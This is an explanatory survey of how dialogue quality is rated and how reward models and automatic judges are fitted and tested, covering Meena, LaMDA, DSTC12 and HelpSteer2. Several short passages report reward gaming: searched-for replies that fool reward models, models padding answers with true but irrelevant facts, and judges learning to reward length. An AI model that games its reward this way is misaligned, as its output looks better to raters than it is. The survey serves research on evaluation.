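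The choice of examples also matters. In Bukharin and colleagues' test, replies borrowed from other prompts never fooled the original reward model, while the replies found by the search fooled it every time. If Deriu and Cieliebak's negative examples were bad replies that AutoJudge already scored low, AutoJudge could have learned little from them. Bukharin and colleagues also retrained a whole language model rather than one matrix, so their success doesn't show which of the two reasons mattered more for AutoJudge. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) likewise found that chatbots drifted less from their starting point when the reward model had been trained on adversarial examples.

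This search looks for replies on which two reward models disagree, so it will miss a surface feature that both have learned from similar ratings. For example, both might favor longer replies, a preference that later made RLHF-trained chatbots more verbose.

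## Meena and LaMDA: rating specificity separately to penalise filler

The raters behind ADEM, MILABOT and AutoJudge gave each reply a single score, so a generic reply could do well by being acceptable. MILABOT's developers noticed that crowdworkers overrated such replies, so they lowered the scores by hand. For its 2020 chatbot Meena, Google instead asked raters whether a reply made sense and, separately, whether it was specific to the context. Two years later, it trained another chatbot, LaMDA, to predict ratings like these and use its predictions to choose its replies. Google has since replaced both chatbots, but researchers still use the questions.

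### A bot with two replies

Google's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020) points out that "I don't know" is a sensible answer to any question but isn't specific. Chatbots of the time gave such answers much more often than people did.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper on Meena, scores replies using two yes-or-no questions. Raters first decide whether a reply makes sense in its context and, if it does, whether it is specific. If someone says they love Eurovision, "Me too" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit many other remarks. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is specific. A chatbot's sensibleness is the percentage of its replies that raters call sensible, its specificity is the percentage they call specific, and its combined score is the average of the two.

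Since nonsense can't count as specific, the combined score amounts to giving each reply 0 for nonsense, ½ for a sensible but generic reply and 1 for a specific one. A chatbot that never says anything specific can't get above 50%.

Google built GenericBot to show why the second question was needed. The bot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Google compared it with DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft had trained on Reddit conversations.

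| Chatbot | Sensible | Specific | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

GenericBot, which uses only two stock phrases, beats the neural network DialoGPT on sensibleness alone. DialoGPT is well ahead on the combined score, which weights sensibleness and specificity equally. GenericBot would win only if sensibleness got more than 83% of the weight. Meena's combined score was 79%, compared with 86% for people.

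Specificity is harder to rate than sensibleness. Agreement among Meena's raters was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The ADEM team had dropped a similar question because their raters reached a kappa of 0.31 at best. But Meena's evaluation used five raters per reply, and by the formula given earlier, averaging their ratings would raise reliability to about 0.78 for sensibleness and 0.68 for specificity. Google used a majority vote instead, which is slightly less reliable because it discards some information. The ADEM team had only one rating per reply, so they had more reason to drop the question.

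### Labels for three qualities

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) added a third question, whether a reply is interesting, because a reply can be sensible and specific but still dull. For example, if someone asks how to throw a ball, the reply could be that you pick it up and then throw it. Raters were to call a reply interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was witty, unexpected or insightful.

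Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about anything they liked, each 14 to 30 turns long. The paper gives the total as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, probably because the smaller figure counts only LaMDA's turns. Five other crowdworkers then answered the questions about each reply with "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a reply got a label if at least three of them said "yes". Their instructions were to choose the worse answer whenever they were unsure, and to mark a reply as not specific if it seemed "at all generic".

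As with Meena, the labels are nested. Raters judged whether a reply was specific only if they found it sensible, and whether it was interesting only if they found it specific. Each reply therefore falls into one of four levels: nonsense, generic, specific but not interesting, or specific and interesting.

Thoppilan and colleagues don't report how well raters agreed on any of the three qualities. They acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement and made only limited efforts to compare crowdworkers' ratings with experts'.

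### Training a chatbot to rate itself

Unlike ADEM and AutoJudge, which were separate from the chatbots they scored, LaMDA both generates replies and rates them. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so the researchers wrote each rating as text. Each training example contained the context, a marker, the reply, the name of a quality and then a 1 or a 0. For instance, "not much" as a reply to "What's up?" might be followed by the word "sensible" and a 1, or by "interesting" and a 0. The researchers trained the model to predict only the final digit.

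After training, LaMDA's predicted rating is the probability it assigns to a 1. Each rating takes only a few more steps of computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply by the time it finishes writing.

This kind of training has the same weakness as squared error. Suppose the model can't distinguish between *n* replies, of which *k* have the label 1. The usual loss for predicting text is

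−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = k/n, the average label. So LaMDA too could learn to reward a surface feature such as length.

### Choosing a reply

LaMDA writes several candidate replies and drops any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. The safety predictor came from a separate set of 8,000 conversations, in which three workers checked each reply against a list of rules, such as not encouraging self-harm. LaMDA then ranks the remaining candidates by

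score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sends the one with the highest score.

Suppose a user says that they have just adopted an old greyhound. Here are two possible replies with invented probabilities:

| Reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That's great!" | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 3.02 |
| "Has he claimed the sofa yet? Greyhounds sleep most of the day." | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 3.79 |

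LaMDA's formula ranks the reply about the sofa above "That's great!" because the sofa reply gains 1.04 on the other two qualities and loses 0.27 on sensibleness. A judge trained to rate sensibleness alone would rank "That's great!" higher.

Because the labels are nested, the formula is also an expected score, like the one MILABOT used. Nonsense is worth 0 points, a generic reply 3, a specific one 4 and an interesting one 5. A reply that will turn out to be either specific or nonsense therefore needs a better than 75% chance of being specific to beat a safe generic one. With equal weights, the points would be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold would be 50%. Thoppilan and colleagues say only that they tripled the weight on sensibleness because this worked well for all their measures.

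### How much LaMDA improved

The researchers tested LaMDA on 1,477 short conversations from the Meena project. Each version of the model wrote the next reply in each conversation, and five crowdworkers labelled each reply under the same three-vote rule. The figures below are for the largest version, which has 137 billion parameters.

| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
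| Before training on ratings | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| After training on quality and safety ratings | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |

With this many replies, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points, so it is unlikely to explain any of the three gains. Specificity improved most. The share of replies that made sense but were generic (the first column minus the second) fell from 30.4% to 15.7%. Before training on ratings, making the model bigger had hardly improved specificity, which was 46.5% with 2 billion parameters and 49.8% with 137 billion. The finished 2-billion-parameter LaMDA reached 74.8%.

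After the training, more of LaMDA's replies were interesting, but only because more of them were specific. The share of specific replies that were also interesting fell slightly, from 32% (15.8 out of 49.8) to 30%.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ranking. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predictors to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of existing conversations, then trained LaMDA to write replies like those. The older version chose among candidate replies by their probability and length. The two versions therefore differ both in how they write replies and in how they choose among them. The researchers don't report how accurately the predictors matched held-out ratings, so the predictors can't be compared with ADEM or AutoJudge on that measure.

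The conversations in the test were new, but crowdworkers answered the same questions that had produced the training labels. If LaMDA had learned to exploit a taste that crowdworkers share, the test would have counted this as an improvement. The test conversations also had at most three turns, too few to expose habits that become tiresome over time. Thoppilan and colleagues mention some, such as repeatedly promising to answer a question later or trying to end the conversation early.

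### Specific, interesting and false

A third reply to the greyhound's owner might be "Did you know the first dog in orbit was a greyhound?" This is false, since Laika was a mongrel. But if few raters know that, LaMDA could reasonably predict 0.80 for sensible, 0.80 for specific and 0.75 for interesting, which gives a score of 3.95, higher than the scores of the other two replies.

The rating instructions told workers to mark anything factually wrong as not making sense, but did not tell them to look anything up, so a false reply would pass unless the rater happened to spot the error. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's first draft adds that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. The draft is specific and sounds interesting, but Miró's career was mostly over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

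Later research gives little reason to trust unaided raters to judge accuracy. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers labelled as high or low confidence. Ratings averaged 3.77 for answers labelled high and 3.62 for those labelled low. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were the same two figures, so the label affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares pairs of chatbot answers. Voters favoured confident statements about as strongly as factual correctness (0.10 and 0.11 on the toolkit's scale) and slightly disfavoured answers that admitted uncertainty (−0.05).

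LaMDA's developers assessed factual claims with a separate measure, groundedness. It is the percentage of replies containing factual claims in which those claims are supported by a known source. For this measure, workers did have to check every claim with a search tool. Groundedness rose from 57.9% to 67.9% after the training on quality and safety ratings, so pursuing specific and interesting replies did not make LaMDA less factual overall. It rose again, to 73.2%, after LaMDA learned to use a search tool itself.

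That second rise did little to reduce the number of unsupported replies. The paper also reports supported replies as a percentage of all replies, so the unsupported share can be calculated. Replies with unsupported claims fell from about 30% of the total to 24% after the training on ratings, but only to 23% with the search tool. LaMDA was making factual claims more often by then, so nearly as many replies contained unsupported claims even though the rate of support had improved.

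### Separate scales since LaMDA

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) still asks people to mark replies as sensible, specific and interesting, with the same example about a tennis fan that LaMDA's raters saw. Researchers now also ask language models to score replies on several scales, and it is doubtful whether those scores measure different things. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) used two such judges on replies from a family of small language models. One judge, Themis, scored four qualities, including interestingness and how well a reply maintained the context, and these scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 with one another. GPT-4's scores on four other scales had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, while the correlations between the two judges were only moderate.

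The four scores may move together because some of the models had no training in conversation and wrote very poor replies, which deserve low scores on every scale. But GPT-4 also gave all four scores in a single answer, so one overall impression could easily have shaped them all. GenericBot's replies scored low on Google's second question despite scoring high on the first. Scores that nearly always move together can't show that kind of difference.

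Developers have also built separate scales, including one for factual accuracy, into the rewards they use for training. This can create a new kind of filler. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct learned to write short answers with few claims. When they rewarded detail as well, the model could pad its answers with true but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

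Their final reward for an answer with T claims, of which F are correct, is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR,

where R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. Averaged over six tests, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points, while the answers contained 23% more correct facts. The researchers still had to choose λ and μ, which decide how many extra facts make up for a false one, just as Google had to choose how much sensibleness to give up for a more specific reply.

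*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses similar gaming of rewards that credit an answer for each criterion it covers on a list. It adds a second objective that requires every part of the answer to be correct and necessary.

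## Public comparisons of dialogue judges on new chatbots

The ADEM, MILABOT and AutoJudge teams mostly tested their judges on ratings they had collected themselves. In a public comparison, organizers supply the conversations and ratings, and every team's judge scores the same conversations. The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions, has run several such comparisons. The twelfth challenge, DSTC12, tested judges on newer chatbots than those in its development data. The organizers' baseline, a small language model that had not been fitted to the ratings, came first with an average correlation of only 0.168 with human ratings.

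### Older chatbots for development, newer ones for the test

In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), undergraduates talked to a chatbot for roughly 15 turns and then filled in a survey about the conversation. The 185 development conversations came from early 2023 (ChatGPT, GPT-3 and BlenderBot 3) and early 2024 (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Mixtral). The 120 test conversations came from late 2024 (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3 70B and Cohere's Command R+). From 2024 on, the organizers assigned topics, such as finding an apartment or talking about something silly.

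The survey covered ten qualities of the whole conversation: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. The raters had held the conversations themselves, unlike MILABOT's crowdworkers, who rated isolated replies. Only one person rated each conversation, so nobody can calculate the noise ceiling.

Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, because the organizers wanted entries that did more than prompt GPT-4. Eleven teams registered for the track, but only two entered this part.

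### A small prompted model in first place

The baseline was Llama-3-8B, prompted with a brief description of each quality and asked for scores from 1 to 5. Team 1, from the telecoms company Orange and Aix-Marseille University, entered four systems, which Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. Team 1's official result of 0.150 came from the system that only prompted language models. A hybrid of prompted models and regressors fitted to human ratings got 0.14. Team 2 also used prompting. The table gives each system's Spearman correlation with the students' ratings.

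| Quality | Baseline, prompted | Team 1, prompted | Team 2, prompted | Team 1, fitted regressors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 0.234 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Non-repetition | 0.385 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
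| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Overall | 0.377 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Average, ignoring signs | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.15 |
| Average, keeping signs | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The organizers ranked teams by average absolute correlation, because some scales may have been reversed. This rule also rewards a judge that ranks conversations backwards. For example, Team 1's fourth system, a set of classifiers, had a correlation of −0.28 on relevance, which counts as better than the baseline. Random scores would average about 0.07 under this rule, since the expected absolute value of a chance correlation over *n* conversations is about √(2/π) / √(n − 1). If the signs are kept, the regressors tie with the baseline.

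It is hard to tell whether any scale was reversed. Skill is the most likely, because all three prompted systems correlated negatively with it. But the students answered almost the same question about skill, talent and capability, and the correlations with talent and capability were positive. The baseline's prompt also described skill and talent in nearly the same words, yet its correlation was −0.10 with skill and 0.10 with talent.

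Chance could easily explain differences of that size, so the lead of 0.018 over Team 1 means very little. Mendonça and colleagues call most of the correlations statistically significant, but with 120 conversations a correlation has to exceed about 0.18 to be significant, and only 10 of the 30 official ones do. The overview lists only six participants for the test set, with about 20 conversations each, so one unusually generous student could have affected a sixth of the ratings.

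### What fitting and prompting take from ratings

Team 1's regressors learned from ratings by minimizing squared error, as ADEM had. The team trained a separate copy of ModernBERT, a text encoder with 395 million parameters, for each quality. Such a judge can learn how a particular group of raters uses the scale, as well as raters' tastes and surface features. Half of the development conversations did not provide enough training data, so the team added two older datasets and guessed which of their qualities matched the new ones, for example using ratings of "likeable" as ratings of empathy.

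A prompted judge can score conversations without any ratings, and the baseline's prompt contained none. Developers can still use ratings to choose the prompt. Team 1 tried several prompts, three language models and various ways of shortening the conversation, then kept the combination whose scores best matched people's ratings for each quality. Some of its prompts included three rated conversations as examples. Choosing among a few dozen combinations gives a judge far less opportunity to pick up surface features than adjusting millions of parameters does.

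A language model already has preferences before it is used as a judge, partly from RLHF and therefore partly from other raters. In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) describe a reply about tennis rackets that contained the word "weed". People rated its appropriateness 4.7 out of 5, but ChatGPT gave it 1. The researchers suspect that RLHF had taught ChatGPT to avoid the subject of weed.

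The regressors had looked much better than the prompts on the half of the development data that Team 1 kept for validation, where their correlations were 0.79 for relevance, 0.75 for non-repetition, 0.79 for proactivity and 0.68 for curiosity. But none of the four correlations exceeded 0.14 on the test set. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and also point out that the scores had different ranges in the two sets.

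A more specific possible explanation is that the two development collections used different scales. All four qualities officially ran from 0 to 100 in the development data, yet most scores lay between 6 and 10. If half the conversations had scores out of 10 and the other half had higher scores out of 100, a regressor that recognized only which half a conversation came from would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.87. The halves would be easy to recognize because BlenderBot 3 and Claude write very differently. Prompted judges, which had not learned to tell the collections apart, had correlations of only −0.02 to 0.19 on the same four qualities.

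### One misjudged chatbot

Mendonça and colleagues found that every automatic judge scored Mistral favourably relative to the other chatbots, while people ranked it significantly lower. They think this is probably why correlations fell so much from the development set to the test set.

One misjudged chatbot can do a lot of damage when there are only six. Suppose a judge puts five of them in the right order but ranks people's least favourite first. That chatbot is five places out, and each of the others is one place out. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is

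1 − 6 × (5² + 5 × 1²) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.14.

The challenge measured correlation over individual conversations, so differences between conversations with the same chatbot count too. The formula used earlier to separate ADEM's agreement within and between sources also applies here, with ranks in place of scores. If 30% of the variance in each set of ranks lies between chatbots and the correlation within each chatbot is 0.2, misplacing that one chatbot lowers the overall correlation from 0.44 to 0.18, even though the judge is no worse at telling good conversations from bad ones with the same chatbot.

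Mistral is probably only part of the explanation, since the regressors' validation results may already have been inflated. Recomputing the correlations without Mistral's conversations would show how much Mistral contributed, but the overview doesn't include that analysis.

It also doesn't explain why the judges favored Mistral. They may have had a preference in common. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language models judged which of two answers showed more awareness of the user's context. They agreed with each other 80% of the time but with people only 40% of the time, hardly better than chance. The study compared single answers rather than conversations, but the result suggests that agreement among prompted judges is weak evidence that they are right.

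### Earlier judges on other people's data

Researchers had seen judges lose their rank on new data before. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, ran 23 judges and word-overlap scores on ten datasets. Here are some of the Spearman correlations for single replies:

| Judge | TopicalChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
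| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

A different judge comes first in each column. USR's developers had trained it on TopicalChat, where it came first, and GRADE's developers had collected the ratings for the ConvAI2 and DailyDialog columns. ADEM had a significant positive correlation only on Twitter, where its training data came from. METEOR, which counts shared words and allows for synonyms, did well on replies from simple chatbots but poorly on replies from better ones.

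Yeh and colleagues conclude that most judges do best on the datasets their developers first tested them on. Fitting to human ratings can't be the only reason, because USR and GRADE learned without them, mainly by telling real replies from random ones. Developers also make design choices with a particular dataset in mind. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) describes a similar result in the tenth challenge, where judges did worse on the test data than on the development data.

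Prompting made a large difference in the eleventh challenge, DSTC11. Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues entered several versions of their judge, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison of prompting with trained encoders. On single replies in English, the encoders correlated with human judgments at 0.26 on average, and ChatGPT with a one-line prompt at 0.46. Using human ratings to weight ChatGPT's scores for different qualities raised this to 0.48, and adding the encoders made almost no further difference. The encoders had also taken months to develop, compared with about a day for the prompts. However, this was not a test of judges fitted directly to ratings, because the encoders had learned mostly from artificial bad replies and Reddit data, and ratings were used only to weight their scores.

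The winning judge did not come first in every test. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, report two tests on whole English conversations. The winner beat the organizers' baseline by 0.53 to 0.24 in the first, but the baseline won by 0.48 to 0.30 in the second, which used paraphrased text and had only 59 conversations. The Spanish test had only three conversations but made up a third of the multilingual average.

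The DSTC11 rating criteria also included length. Raters scored "content richness", which the organizers defined as being informative, "with long sentences including multiple entities". Giving longer replies higher scores for content richness would therefore have been consistent with the definition.

### Stronger judges since

DSTC12's limit of 13 billion parameters excluded the strongest judges. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested larger ones on 600 conversations in six languages, in which language models played the users. OpenAI's o3 had the highest Spearman correlation with human annotators on overall quality, at 0.475. GPT-5 reached 0.458 and DeepSeek-V3 only 0.282. Agreement between two annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.26 in Chinese to 0.47 in English, so the best judges probably matched people's overall ratings about as well as another annotator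 would.

The judges were much worse at spotting particular faults. For lack of empathy and lack of common sense, even the top judges had an F1 score below 0.4. F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms. Human annotators did significantly better on both faults. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to find conversations with faults, so faults that language models tend to miss are probably under-represented.

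In 2026, several studies found judges agreeing with people at least as well as people agree with each other, mostly in conversations with a definite purpose:

- In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.68 with human annotators, who had 0.65 with one another. The test used 37 conversations.
- In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini judged which of two conversations would satisfy a user more. They agreed with people in 59% of ratings, while people agreed with each other in 47%.
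- In *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), automatic scores of 2,000 sales conversations had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, compared with 0.82 between pairs of raters. The agreement also held within each of the five levels of difficulty.

Results for everyday conversation are more mixed. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between the judgments of language models and people. But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on 50 samples from DailyDialog and reached correlations of only 0.34 for a reply's intention and 0.35 for its style, even after extensive work on the prompt.

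None of these studies used the DSTC12 conversations, so they can't show whether a stronger judge would also have overrated Mistral. Newer models are not always better judges, however. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), the judgments of OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to human judgments than those of its later GPT-5.1, which reported too much repetition and too few misunderstandings.

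## HelpSteer2: averaging ratings and scoring verbosity separately

DSTC12's regressors lost most of their accuracy on new chatbots, but developers still fit judges to human data when they need a reward model. Training a chatbot requires scoring a vast number of answers, and a fitted judge scores each one with about as much computation as generating a single token (a word or part of one). A prompted model may generate hundreds of tokens before it gives a score. In 2024 Nvidia released HelpSteer2, a set of ratings for fitting such judges. These judges minimize squared error, as ADEM did, but they score long answers from language models and predict verbosity separately from helpfulness.

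### Keeping the three closest ratings

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because their raters could not be expected to judge them, and sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics. Each of the 10,681 prompts got two answers from different sources. Nvidia's own models wrote 86% of the answers, the Mixtral model wrote 8% and people wrote 6%. The answers averaged 1,493 characters, three times as long as those in Nvidia's previous dataset, HelpSteer.

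The contractor Scale AI supplied about 1,000 raters in the United States. They scored the two answers to each prompt one after the other, from 0 to 4 on five scales: helpfulness (overall quality), correctness (which includes completeness), coherence, complexity (how advanced the language is) and verbosity (how wordy or detailed the answer is, given what the prompt asked for).

Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of the answers must have needed the extra two. Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed best and averaged them. If the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, it dropped the prompt and both answers, which removed about 10% of the data. Together with the contractor's own checks, this filtering discarded about half of all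 ratings.

Suppose five raters give an answer 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 for helpfulness. The mean is 2.8, but the rule keeps only the three 4s, so the judge is trained to give the answer a 4. This is an improvement if the two low ratings were careless, but if those raters had looked up a claim and found it false, the rule discards the best evidence. MACE estimates which raters are trustworthy, whereas this rule always keeps the three ratings closest to each other.

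Under squared error, fitting a judge to the mean of three ratings gives the same result as fitting it to each rating separately. Only removing outliers changes what the judge learns.

The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
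| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidance and quality checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Raters' agreement on coherence may be low because nearly all the answers were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so the ratings varied little. Agreement on verbosity barely rose after the last step, which filtered on helpfulness alone.

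Much of the rise probably comes from selection. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released raters' choices between the same pairs of answers and reported that a similar filter raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, although no rater changed a choice.

The filter seemed to make a better judge. RewardBench measures how often a judge scores the better of two answers higher, across 2,985 prompts. A judge trained on the filtered choices scored 93.7%. Adding back the pairs on which raters disagreed widely lowered this to 92.7%, and using every rater's choice lowered it to 92.3%.

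### Five predictions, one score

The judge starts from Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The model reads the conversation and the answer, and a linear layer turns its vector at the end of the answer into five predictions. Fitting minimizes

Σ Σₖ (ŝₖ − yₖ)²,

where the outer sum runs over answers, ŝₖ is the prediction on scale *k*, and yₖ is the mean of the three ratings. ADEM's developers had frozen its encoder, but here fitting adjusts the language model as well as the last layer.

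Choosing between two answers requires a single number. The model card, *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, recommends

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity.

Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench, not by asking raters. They also reported the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, so that figure is somewhat inflated.

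Here are two invented answers that differ only in verbosity:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7.65 |
| Wordy | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6.85 |

The wordy answer loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. To make up that loss through helpfulness alone, it would need a helpfulness rating about 1.2 points higher.

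The formula can also penalize wordiness twice. The raters' guidelines include a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 3 and 2. Both get full marks for correctness and coherence. The sentence has already lost a point of helpfulness for its extra words, and the formula then subtracts 0.8 for verbosity. It adds back 0.55 because the sentence's language counts as slightly more complex, so the sentence scores 6.7 and "No" scores 7.6.

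### Whether the verbosity scale removes length from helpfulness

In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness had a Pearson correlation of 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with the number of characters. In the older HelpSteer data, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.20. Wang and colleagues infer that verbosity influenced the new raters less. Alternatively, the older answers, at about 500 characters, may often have been too short to be complete, so extra length improved them.

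Length can affect ratings even when its correlation with them is near zero. Extra detail may raise the rating of an essay but lower the rating of an answer to a yes-or-no question, and the two effects can cancel out across the dataset. A judge that reads the prompt could learn both effects.

The researchers argue that a judge trained only on people's choices between responses may mistake length for quality, while one that also predicts verbosity can tell the two apart. The loss function gives only weak support for this, because each prediction has its own weights in the last layer and the loss is a sum of five separate errors. If the language model's vectors were fixed, adding the verbosity ratings would not change the helpfulness predictions.

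The verbosity ratings can therefore affect the helpfulness prediction only by changing the vectors, and it is uncertain whether this makes the prediction depend more or less on length. The ratings might help the model represent length and quality separately, but they would also make length easier to read from the vector, and the model will use length to predict helpfulness if that reduces the error. If raters favor longer responses, or if length correlates with some quality that the judge detects poorly, the best helpfulness prediction will depend on length however many other scales there are.

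The obvious test is to train one judge on all five scales and another on helpfulness alone, then compare how strongly their helpfulness predictions depend on length. Wang and colleagues trained both judges but compared only their accuracy on RewardBench, where the judge trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher, at 93.0% against 92.4%. The benchmark's overall score doesn't isolate the effect of length.

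The verbosity score can be subtracted afterwards, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it. Helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of 0.06 and standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.76, so helpfulness rose by about 0.06 × 1.27/0.76 = 0.10 points for each point of verbosity. Since helpfulness has a weight of 0.65, a verbosity weight of −0.065 would cancel that trend. The recommended weight of −0.4 is about six times as large. Some of that penalty may offset the positive weights on the other scales, especially complexity, since wordy answers probably use more complex language.

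Subtracting verbosity also differs from subtracting length. Under the guidelines, two equally long answers can deserve different verbosity ratings if the prompts call for different amounts of detail. An answer can get the top rating whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so the penalty falls on useful detail as well as padding.

When Wang and colleagues trained chatbots against the judge, they used only the first three terms of the score, leaving out complexity and verbosity. The answers still hardly changed in length. With reinforcement learning, the average on a standard set of questions went from 1,514 characters to 1,497. The training was short, but this is what one would expect if the helpfulness and correctness ratings gave little reward for length.

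### Fitting to choices instead

Most reward models learn from choices between two answers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting minimizes −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the choice people made.

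Because ratings record a level of quality, a predicted helpfulness of 4 means an excellent answer to any prompt, and a developer can discard every answer below some threshold. But a five-point scale is coarse. When two answers in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

Choices capture these small differences but don't record how good either answer is. Adding the same number to both answers' scores leaves s_A − s_B unchanged, and that number can differ for every prompt. The best judge in the HelpSteer2-Preference study gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A choice also doesn't show how much better the winner was, unless the rater says so.

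One benefit of losing the level is that anything that depends only on the conversation cancels out, so a judge fitted to choices gains nothing from learning that late turns get low ratings, as AutoJudge may have done. Length doesn't cancel, because it differs between the two answers. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the judge can detect only which answer is longer. Its loss is smallest when it predicts 60%, which means scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, so it learns to reward length just as a judge fitted to ratings would.

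For a direct comparison, Wang and colleagues used choices that raters had made after scoring both answers. The raters said whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better, and had to choose the shorter one if the two were otherwise tied. Filtering left 6,766 pairs for training. Every judge in the table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| How the judge was fitted | RewardBench accuracy |
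| --- | --- |
| Squared error, five scales | 92.4% |
| Squared error, helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of the choice only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference (1 to 3) | 92.7% |
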